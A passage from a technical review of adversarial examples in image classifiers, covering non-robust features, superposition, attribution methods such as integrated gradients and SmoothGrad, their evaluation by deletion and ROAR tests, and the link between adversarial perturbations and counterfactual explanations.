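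Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. In a version with two measurements, the first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and the second alone 99.4%. The most accurate rule gives them weights of 1 and 125 and is right 99.6% of the time. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.1 hardly affects the first but can reverse the sign of the second, and the rule's accuracy falls to about 2%. A rule that used only the first measurement would still be right 82% of the time. The large weight on the second measurement therefore makes the rule both more accurate on unaltered inputs and more vulnerable to attack.

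To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class on the list, so that the target for a bird is "cat" and the target for a cat is "deer".
3. Use PGD to add a small perturbation that makes the network output the target class.
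4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The table gives the new network's accuracy on the unmodified test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as dog and bird.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
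| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, almost every label in the new training data looks wrong. In the next-class version, every picture of a cat is labelled "deer", and only pictures of birds are labelled "cat". Someone who learned from these pictures would call every cat a deer and score zero on the test. Yet the new network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, when guessing would give 10%. It could only have learned about cats from the faint perturbations added to the birds. If those perturbations had only exploited a quirk of the first network, they wouldn't have helped the new one recognise real cats.

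This account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar images will learn many of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations from the original network.

In another experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced the same response as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the adjusted CIFAR-10 images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% on images perturbed within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave zero at that budget. Changing only the data therefore made a network more robust, though far less so than the adversarially trained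 network, which scored 70.9%.

### Do perturbations always carry features?

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, tested whether the perturbations had also strengthened robust features a little. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the target class. With random targets, the feature starts out unrelated to the new labels, so even this small shift creates a correlation that a network can learn. A linear classifier limited to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target images. It reached only 6.8% after training on the next-class images, because their robust features point to the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy from next-class images is therefore stronger evidence for non-robust features than the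 63.3% from random-target images.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify correctly from entirely mislabelled images, even unperturbed ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, suggested that the errors themselves can carry useful information. For example, a fairly accurate model may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A new model trained on that mistake can learn the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. If so, the wrong labels pass on useful features in both experiments.

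*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs perturbations that don't contain useful features. The method lowers one network's loss for the target class and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class, so that the perturbation fools only the first network. The table compares this method with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| | PGD | Nakkiran's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
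| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean accuracy after next-class training | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the labels as a person would, predicting the next class for 75.9% of the clean test images.

Nakkiran also showed that overfitting can make a network sensitive even when the data contain no fragile features. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit even the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer for almost every test image.

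Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. Their point was that fixing the bugs would leave the features, and with them much of the sensitivity. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* had also criticized their definition because it counts a feature as useful and non-robust even if it only blends a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing. They accepted this criticism. The next-class experiment excludes such blends, because a new network couldn't learn anything about real images from an attack on the fragile part.

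Ordinary attacks produce both kinds of perturbation, in proportions that depend on the budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They counted a perturbation as a bug of the attacked network if it hardly changed the copies' average output, and as a change of features if it changed that output about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class. The table shows the share of successful PGD perturbations that had less than a tenth of the effect of such a swap.

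| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Most successful perturbations against an ordinary network are bugs at 1/255, but almost none are at 8/255. Nakkiran's perturbations show that bugs also exist at 8/255, but PGD rarely finds them unless the attacker deliberately searches for them. One weakness of the measure is that the copies share the attacked network's design, data and training method, so a quirk caused by any of these would also affect the copies and count as a feature.

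Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built datasets meant to contain only robust or only non-robust features. They trained networks on these datasets with labels and with three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove noise. To judge what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal features and divided the accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Perturbations also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. They concluded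 that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

That conclusion narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues without overturning it. Training without labels does little to reinforce faint patterns that are useful mainly for predicting labels. The patterns still predict the labels of unmodified images, so they are useful by the original definition. But not every good learning method will find them, and transfer between two networks depends on how similarly they were trained.

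Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on supposedly robust data were much less robust than adversarially trained ones, and inferred that robust features alone aren't enough. Crawford and colleagues saw the same gap, with accuracies of 2.0% and 61.6% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but explained it differently. Only about a tenth of the successful perturbations at that budget were bugs, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features from the supposedly robust images. This could happen if the two kinds of feature are hard to separate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, hypothesised that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can recognise. They reasoned that robust networks should then be better sources of transferable perturbations. Their experiments confirmed this,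 as did those of Awad and colleagues four years later.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Another proposed cause is the way a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units produces 20 numbers for each input, and researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this 20-dimensional space. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The overlaps usually cause only small errors because few features are active at once.

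An attacker can make the overlaps add up. Suppose a target feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 50 other features. Activating each of the 50 by 0.05 makes the target feature appear active at 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, even if the image doesn't contain it. This is the same sum as in the linear explanation, with internal features in place of pixels. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such interference could cause adversarial examples.

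Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy models and in a real image classifier. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them all. The model stores more features when they are rarer in the training data, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition as well as measure it. They trained 30 models and attacked each with an ℓ2 perturbation of 10% of the average input length. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

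Adversarial training of the toy models also reduced superposition. But many adversarially trained models were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition doesn't fully determine robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters too.

In a real classifier, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test whether adversarial training reduces superposition, but not whether less superposition makes the network robust, because they had no way to change its superposition. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time and should do this less accurately when there is more superposition. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks.

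Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the smaller errors, but adversarial training might make the activations vary along fewer directions, which could make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. In the network's last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images, which the interference account predicts, but FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many.

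In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi tried to connect superposition with non-robust features, using the same kind of toy model but scaling 30 "robust" features by 6.0 and 70 "non-robust" ones by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by abandoning non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

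The choice of amplitudes largely determined that the model would drop the small features if it had to drop any. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the large features. This is roughly 0.9 to 1.4 with the published data-generating code. A non-robust feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attack can be several times its size, while an active robust feature is always at least 4.7. The model's loss also uses squared errors, so failing to reconstruct a non-robust feature adds at most 0.04 to the loss, while failing to reconstruct a robust one can add 36. The experiment has no class labels, so "non-robust" here means small compared with the attack, whereas Ilyas and colleagues meant features that predict a label until someone perturbs them.

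Low amplitude alone didn't make the model drop the features, since ordinary training sometimes kept them all. In a separate experiment, Elimadi gave all the features the same amplitude, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training. This is better evidence that adversarial training reduces the number of stored features, although Elimadi chose the sparsity levels from the range where this difference appears consistently. Giving the features many different amplitudes would be more informative, because the cutoff between kept and dropped features should move with the attack budget.

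### Is some sensitivity unavoidable?

Ilyas and colleagues note that for certain data distributions, every decision boundary lies close to a large fraction of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust. For example, if points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, their height above or below the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. A boundary along the equator is therefore within 0.036 of about 95% of the points, although two randomly chosen points are typically 1.4 apart. No other boundary that divides the sphere into equal halves has fewer points this close to it.

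The result depends on the even spread, but photographs fill only a small, structured part of the space of possible pixel values, and classes with a wide gap between them can have a boundary far from both. Such a limit also can't explain most of ordinary networks' sensitivity, since adversarial training has raised robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 from zero to more than 70%. Geometry might still limit how far robust accuracy can rise.

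A shortage of training data is a less permanent obstacle to robustness. In a 2018 theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, because a network that ignores non-robust features gets less information from each image.

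### What would separate the explanations?

Most of these accounts can be true of the same network. A non-robust feature can consist of thousands of tiny pixel changes that add up, as in the linear explanation, and the network can store it in superposition with other features. But sensitivity doesn't require superposition or non-robust features. The rule with two measurements is fragile without superposition, and Nakkiran's network became fragile on black and white squares that had no non-robust features. Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes in networks that classify real images.

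Changing one suspected cause at a time would help to explain why networks are so sensitive. Crawford and colleagues did this for bugs with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it cut the share of bugs among successful perturbations from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. Fragile features need a different remedy, because the average perturbation needed to change the features stayed at 0.013 per value, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

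The corresponding test for superposition would reduce the overlap between features in an ordinary image classifier without changing its training data or the features it uses. The network should become much more robust if interference is the main cause, but robust accuracy would barely rise if the main cause is that the features themselves are fragile, because an attacker could still reverse them.

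## What does an attribution tell us about a worst-case perturbation?

Attacks and attributions can use different parts of the same input gradient. For the three-feature classifier in the hand-worked example, the gradient of the score is (2, −1, 0.5). FGSM uses only its signs, and a saliency map shows only the sizes of its entries, (2, 1, 0.5). The sizes also determine the worst case, since a perturbation with ℓ∞ norm at most ε can lower the score by at most ε times their sum, or 3.5ε.

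With several classes, the gradient of a single score isn't enough to find a worst-case perturbation. If brightening a pixel raises the cat and dog scores equally, the saliency map for "cat" marks the pixel as important, but changing it doesn't bring the image closer to being classified as "dog". An attacker therefore follows the gradient of the loss, or of the difference between two scores.

Many attribution methods divide the difference in score between the input and a baseline among the input's features, rather than reporting the gradient. The feature that accounts for most of this difference may not be the one an attacker would change.

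### Sensitivity and contribution

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the distinction with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone with one more euro to invest should look at the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if this person has already put 50,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 52,500 euros to the final capital and the second only 10,000. The derivatives measure sensitivity, while these amounts measure contribution, here compared with investing nothing.

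The table gives the formulas for five common attribution methods, where S is the score, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The last column shows the results for the three-feature classifier at the input (0.4, 0.3, 0.8), with a baseline of zero.

| Method | Attribution of feature i | Three-feature example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ | (2, −1, 0.5) |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∂S/∂xᵢ over noisy copies of x | (2, −1, 0.5) |
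| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ | (0.8, −0.3, 0.4) |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα | (0.8, −0.3, 0.4) |
| Occlusion | S(x) − S(x with xᵢ set to 0) | (0.8, −0.3, 0.4) |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method follows the straight line from x′ to x, averages the score's derivative with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies each average by the change in that feature. The attributions then add up to S(x) − S(x′). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At any point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ over all features, and integrating this rate along the line gives the total change. In the example, the score rises from −0.6 at the baseline to 0.3 at the input, and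 the attributions add up to the difference, 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9. For a deep network, 20 to 300 gradients are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and comparing the sum of the attributions with S(x) − S(x′) provides a check.

The third feature's attribution is larger in size than the second's, even though the second has twice the weight. This is because the second lies only 0.3 from the baseline, while the third lies 0.8 away. An attacker who chose features by their integrated gradients would change the third before the second, although the same amount of change to the third moves the score half as much.

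Contributions also depend on the baseline. If every baseline feature is 0.5 instead of 0, the integrated gradients become (−0.2, 0.2, 0.15). The first feature, which had the largest positive attribution, now has a negative one, because its value of 0.4 is below the new baseline. The classifier, the input and the smallest successful perturbation are unchanged.

SmoothGrad leaves out the baseline and smooths the gradient instead. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the derivatives for a single pixel can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. They therefore add Gaussian noise to the image, compute the gradient, and average the results over about 50 noisy copies:

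SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂x

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input still measures sensitivity, but over a wider region. *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, whereas an attack budget of 8/255 is about 3% of that range. The averaging can therefore remove a steep local slope that a small attack would exploit.

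LIME and Shapley values need only the model's outputs. LIME generates random variations of the input, for example by hiding patches of an image, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The linear model's weights are the attributions. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the score when that feature is added to those already present, over every order in which the features could be added. If absent features are set to zero, both methods also give (0.8, −0.3, 0.4) for the three-feature classifier.

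Shapley values can differ from integrated gradients when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value everywhere on the straight line between the baseline and the input. Shapley values give each feature ½, because whichever feature is added last raises the minimum from 0 to 1. A small perturbation can change the output only through x₁, so here integrated gradients happen to match the local sensitivity.

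Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what an absent feature means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes between replacing the feature with a reference value and averaging over values that are plausible given the other features. The two generally give different results if the features are correlated. The paper also cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is to be expected between methods that measure sensitivity and methods that measure contribution.

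### How deep networks separate the two

In a linear model, sensitivity and contribution differ only because the features lie at different distances from the baseline. In a deep network, the gradient itself also changes along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has a single input feature x, and its output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1, or saturates. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both the saliency map and gradient times input give the feature no importance, although it is the only feature. Integrated gradients average the derivative along the line from x = 0 to x = 2, where it is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output.

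At that point, the feature has a large contribution and no sensitivity. The output doesn't change until an attacker lowers x by more than 1, so the zero gradient is accurate for small perturbations. It is misleading for larger ones, because the attacker can't tell from it that lowering x far enough would work. Similarly, when an image network has more than enough evidence for a class, weakening one clue slightly may make no difference, even though the clue contributed to the decision.

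Conversely, a feature at or near its baseline value can have a small attribution even when its derivative is large. A black pixel has the value 0, so with a black baseline its integrated gradient is exactly 0, whatever its derivative. Smilkov and colleagues point out that gradient times input could never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised it correctly. But an attacker may still want to change black pixels, since brightening those at the upper left of a handwritten 7 makes it look more like a 9.

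Integrated gradients and PGD both use gradients from many points, but mostly from different ones. PGD stays within ε of the image, whereas integrated gradients cover the whole line from the baseline to the image. For a pixel halfway between black and white, a budget of 8/255 reaches only the last 6% of the line from a black baseline. Gradients from the other 94% may explain much about how the score arose without showing anything about what an attacker can do within the budget.

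### Deletion and insertion

No one knows the correct attribution for a decision by a deep network, so researchers often test attributions by changing the input. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two tests that are still widely used. In the deletion test, they set pixels to zero in order of importance, a few at a time, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

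Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to test attributions without relying on what people consider important. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, an attribution that highlights the road is correct, but it would fail a comparison with boxes people drew around the cars.

RISE, the attribution method introduced with the deletion and insertion metrics, hides random parts of an image thousands of times and rates each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

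The deletion test resembles an attack that may change only a few pixels, and Petsiuk and colleagues describe its aim as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. But the test fixes each pixel's new value, which an attacker could choose. In the three-feature example, setting the second feature to zero raises the score from 0.3 to 0.6 and makes the decision more secure. Raising the same feature by slightly more than 0.3 reverses the decision.

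The replacement value can also determine which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 and found that their deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement. For a linear model, the paper proves that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal when features are replaced with zero. It names the plain gradient as optimal when the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. That proof gets the order backwards, because positive noise on a feature with a positive weight raises the score, so the score drops fastest when the features with the most negative weights are perturbed first. The best method still depends on the replacement, even for a linear model, because with added noise the best order depends only on the weights, not on the feature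 values.

### Letting only the top-ranked features move

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, replaced removal with an adversarial perturbation. For a set of features A, they define

r(A) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every i outside A

If A contains the features that matter most, a small change to them should be enough to alter the label, so r(A) should be small. If the attacker can change only the remaining features, the change needed should be large. Hsieh and colleagues compute both quantities with the top K features as A, repeat this for different values of K, and take the area under each quantity's curve.

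They use PGD with an ℓ2 norm and undo any change to the forbidden features after each step. Like any attack, this gives only upper bounds on the true distances.

The three-feature classifier shows that this test can favour a different ranking than deletion does. The table compares the top two features by gradient size (the first and second) with the top two by integrated gradients (the first and third).

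| Ranking | Score after setting the top two to zero (lower is better) | Smallest ℓ2 change if only the top two move (lower is better) | Smallest ℓ2 change if only the last one moves (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient size | −0.2 | 0.134 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.9 | 0.146 | 0.3 |

Integrated gradients do best on the deletion test, and the gradient does best on the other two. These results always hold in a linear model, as long as the limits on feature values don't restrict the perturbation. The necessary ℓ2 change is smaller when the permitted features have larger weights. The criterion of Hsieh and colleagues favors attributions that measure sensitivity, while deletion with a zero baseline favors those that measure contribution.

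Their results for deep networks show a similar split. The table gives average areas for 100 ImageNet images. SHAP is a widely used way to estimate Shapley values, and leave-one-out occludes one feature at a time. Greedy-AS, their own method, builds up a set of features to do well on the new criterion. For deletion and insertion, random values replace missing pixels.

| Method | Only top features move (lower is better) | Only other features move (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
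| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 45.53 | 27.13 | 276.78 | 86.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.28 | 26.01 | 256.51 | 109.94 |
| SHAP | 60.02 | 18.25 | 143.27 | 28.06 |
| Leave-one-out | 58.46 | 22.29 | 290.10 | 63.90 |
| Random ranking | 56.11 | 17.98 | 314.82 | 31.73 |
| Greedy-AS | 43.97 | 31.62 | 219.52 | 183.66 |

The plain gradient, which many researchers treat as a crude starting point, does slightly better than integrated gradients on the two adversarial tests and worse on the other two. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that it benefits from not assuming a baseline. The linear case suggests that it also benefits because the adversarial tests measure the same thing it does.

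SHAP has by far the best deletion score, but an attacker who can change only its top features needs a larger perturbation than one who can change only randomly chosen features. Its insertion score is also below random. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that its noisy maps pick out pixels that show nothing meaningful but whose removal disrupts the network. Both SHAP and integrated gradients, which they computed with a zero baseline, did much better at deletion and insertion when the replacement value was also close to zero.

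Greedy-AS performs best on both adversarial tests, but it was designed to do so, and Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that this biases the comparison. Hsieh and colleagues had anticipated the problem and also used deletion and insertion tests, where Greedy-AS came first in five of six comparisons across images and text. These results are better evidence for the method, though they don't settle whether the new criterion is the right one for explanations.

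### Importance or strangeness?

When half of an image's pixels are blacked out, a network's score might fall simply because the network has never seen such an image. Sundararajan and colleagues warned of this in 2017, and it was one reason they relied on mathematical properties such as completeness instead of empirical tests.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious the problem is by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

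Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes this retraining part of the evaluation:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks on the damaged training images and measure their accuracy on the damaged test images.

The more accuracy falls when the top-ranked features are removed, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information, and deliberately ranked those four last. When they removed features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed the same until all twelve useless features were gone.

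On three image datasets, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random. Squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave rankings far better than random.

These results don't show that gradients misdescribe the original network. Suppose two features are exact copies and the network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the second a score of zero. But a network retrained without the first can use the second and lose no accuracy, so ROAR rates the correct attribution as useless. ROAR fails here because the information is redundant and the retrained network is a different model, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. For the same reasons, ROAR reveals little about worst-case perturbations, which depend on the gradients of the network under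 attack.

Another problem with retraining is that the pattern of missing pixels can itself reveal the class. A later test, ROAD, addresses this by filling each gap with a noisy estimate based on the surrounding pixels, and needs no retraining, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describe. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry attributions. Similarly, in an experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps was enough to raise its ROAR results on CIFAR-10 to the level of the best methods.

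Picard and colleagues looked for a better replacement value for removed pixels. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as judged by the network's internal activations. Most of the deletion score came from more familiar images, since that test starts with the original photograph. Among existing replacements, those that removed more information also produced images further from the training data. Filling the gaps with realistic scenery doesn't solve this, because it can leave the decisive evidence in place. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, an image generator may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This achieves a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data, but each network needs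 its own image.

Hsieh and colleagues avoid large replacements by keeping the changes small, but an image close to a photograph may still not resemble the training data. Crawford and colleagues found that, at 1/255, most successful perturbations of an ordinary network exploit quirks particular to that network. A pixel can therefore rank highly on this criterion because of such a quirk, even if it plays little part in the network's decisions about ordinary photographs. That is still useful to someone defending the network, because an attacker can submit unfamiliar images. But the objection about strange inputs also applies to this test when it is used to explain why the network labelled an unaltered photograph as it did.

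## Can an adversarial perturbation explain a decision?

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have led to a different decision, for example "you would have got the loan if you had owed 4,000 euros less". Like an adversarial example, it is an input close to the original that gets a different output. Some researchers therefore treat the two as the same thing, and others have built attributions and logical explanations directly on adversarial examples.

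### The same optimisation problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 to help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They search for an input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. They raise λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Szegedy and colleagues had minimised c|δ| + loss(x + δ, l) four years earlier, and the terms correspond almost one to one.

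| | Counterfactual explanation | Adversarial example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed input | x′ | x + δ |
| Wanted output | the decision the person hoped for, y′ | a wrong class, l |
| Penalty for missing it | squared difference from y′ | classification loss for l |
| Size of the change | sum of absolute changes, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data | a norm of δ |
| Balance between the two | λ, on the penalty | c, on the size |

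Counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial perturbations mainly in how they measure distance. Wachter and colleagues used a rescaled ℓ1 norm because it favours changing few features, which makes the resulting advice easier to follow.

A counterfactual and an adversarial attack can have the same solution if both use the ℓ2 norm. For the three-feature classifier, with a squared ℓ2 distance and a target score of 0, the solution to the counterfactual problem is δ = −0.3λw / (1 + 5.25λ). With λ = 1 this is (−0.096, 0.048, −0.024), which leaves a score of 0.048. As λ grows, δ approaches (−0.114, 0.057, −0.029), the smallest ℓ2 perturbation in the hand-worked example. In 2022, Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed several common counterfactual and attack methods. They identified conditions under which the two are equivalent and proved upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. They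 took the similarity as a reason to question how researchers design counterfactual methods.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben accepts that the same procedure can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactuals, but argues that they differ in two ways. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual only needs a different output, whether right or wrong. Closeness also matters more for a counterfactual, because a distant case reveals little about the decision being explained, whereas an attacker can accept a larger change if it still works. This position is compatible with that of Pawelczyk and colleagues, because they compare what the algorithms return, and none of the terms in the table refers to the ground-truth label that Freiesleben's first criterion requires.

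### When is the nearest change good advice?

Suppose a bank's model computes

score = 0.04 · income − 0.1 · debt + 0.5 · computer − 0.8

with amounts in thousands of euros, and grants the loan if the score is at least 0. The third feature is 1 if the person applied from a computer and 0 if they used a phone. An applicant who earns 30,000, owes 8,000 and used a phone scores −0.4, so the bank refuses. Owing 4,000 less would raise the score to 0, and applying from a computer would raise it to 0.1.

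Suppose the refusal was correct because this applicant would default. If someone with half the debt could afford the repayments, halving the debt changes the ground-truth label along with the model's output. The model is right both times, and the counterfactual is useful advice. But switching to a computer leaves the applicant just as unable to repay. The model then grants a loan that it should refuse, so the changed application is an adversarial example under all three definitions of error. It exposes a flaw that the bank should fix, but as advice it would only help the applicant get a loan they can't repay.

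If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the refusal was the mistake, and switching devices corrects it. The same counterfactual then gives the applicant good grounds to contest the decision.

The optimiser can't distinguish these cases, and any distance that reflects effort will favour changing the computer. A designer can forbid changes to features that don't affect repayment, but this also hides the model's use of those features from applicants.

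Even a correct label for the changed input isn't enough to make the change good advice. People with savings accounts may default less often, so the model may be right to favour them on average. But opening an account the day before applying doesn't make anyone more reliable. Good advice needs a change that affects whether this person repays, and the data may not show which changes have that causal effect.

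A decision also usually has many nearest counterfactuals. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) examined 3,755 decisions by tree ensembles on 21 datasets and tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest features, treating values that the trees don't distinguish as the same. The search finished within five minutes for 3,327 decisions. Among these, the median decision had 19 such counterfactuals, and one had 17,697. The distance term also doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual changes few features. When the method of Wachter and colleagues succeeded, it changed about 21 features on average, although changing two was typically enough.

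### An adversarial example as the baseline

Integrated gradients compare an input with a baseline that the user must choose. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) questions whether any fixed baseline can suit all inputs while staying close to the data. An adversarial example seems to solve this problem because it is computed separately for each input and is known to change the decision.

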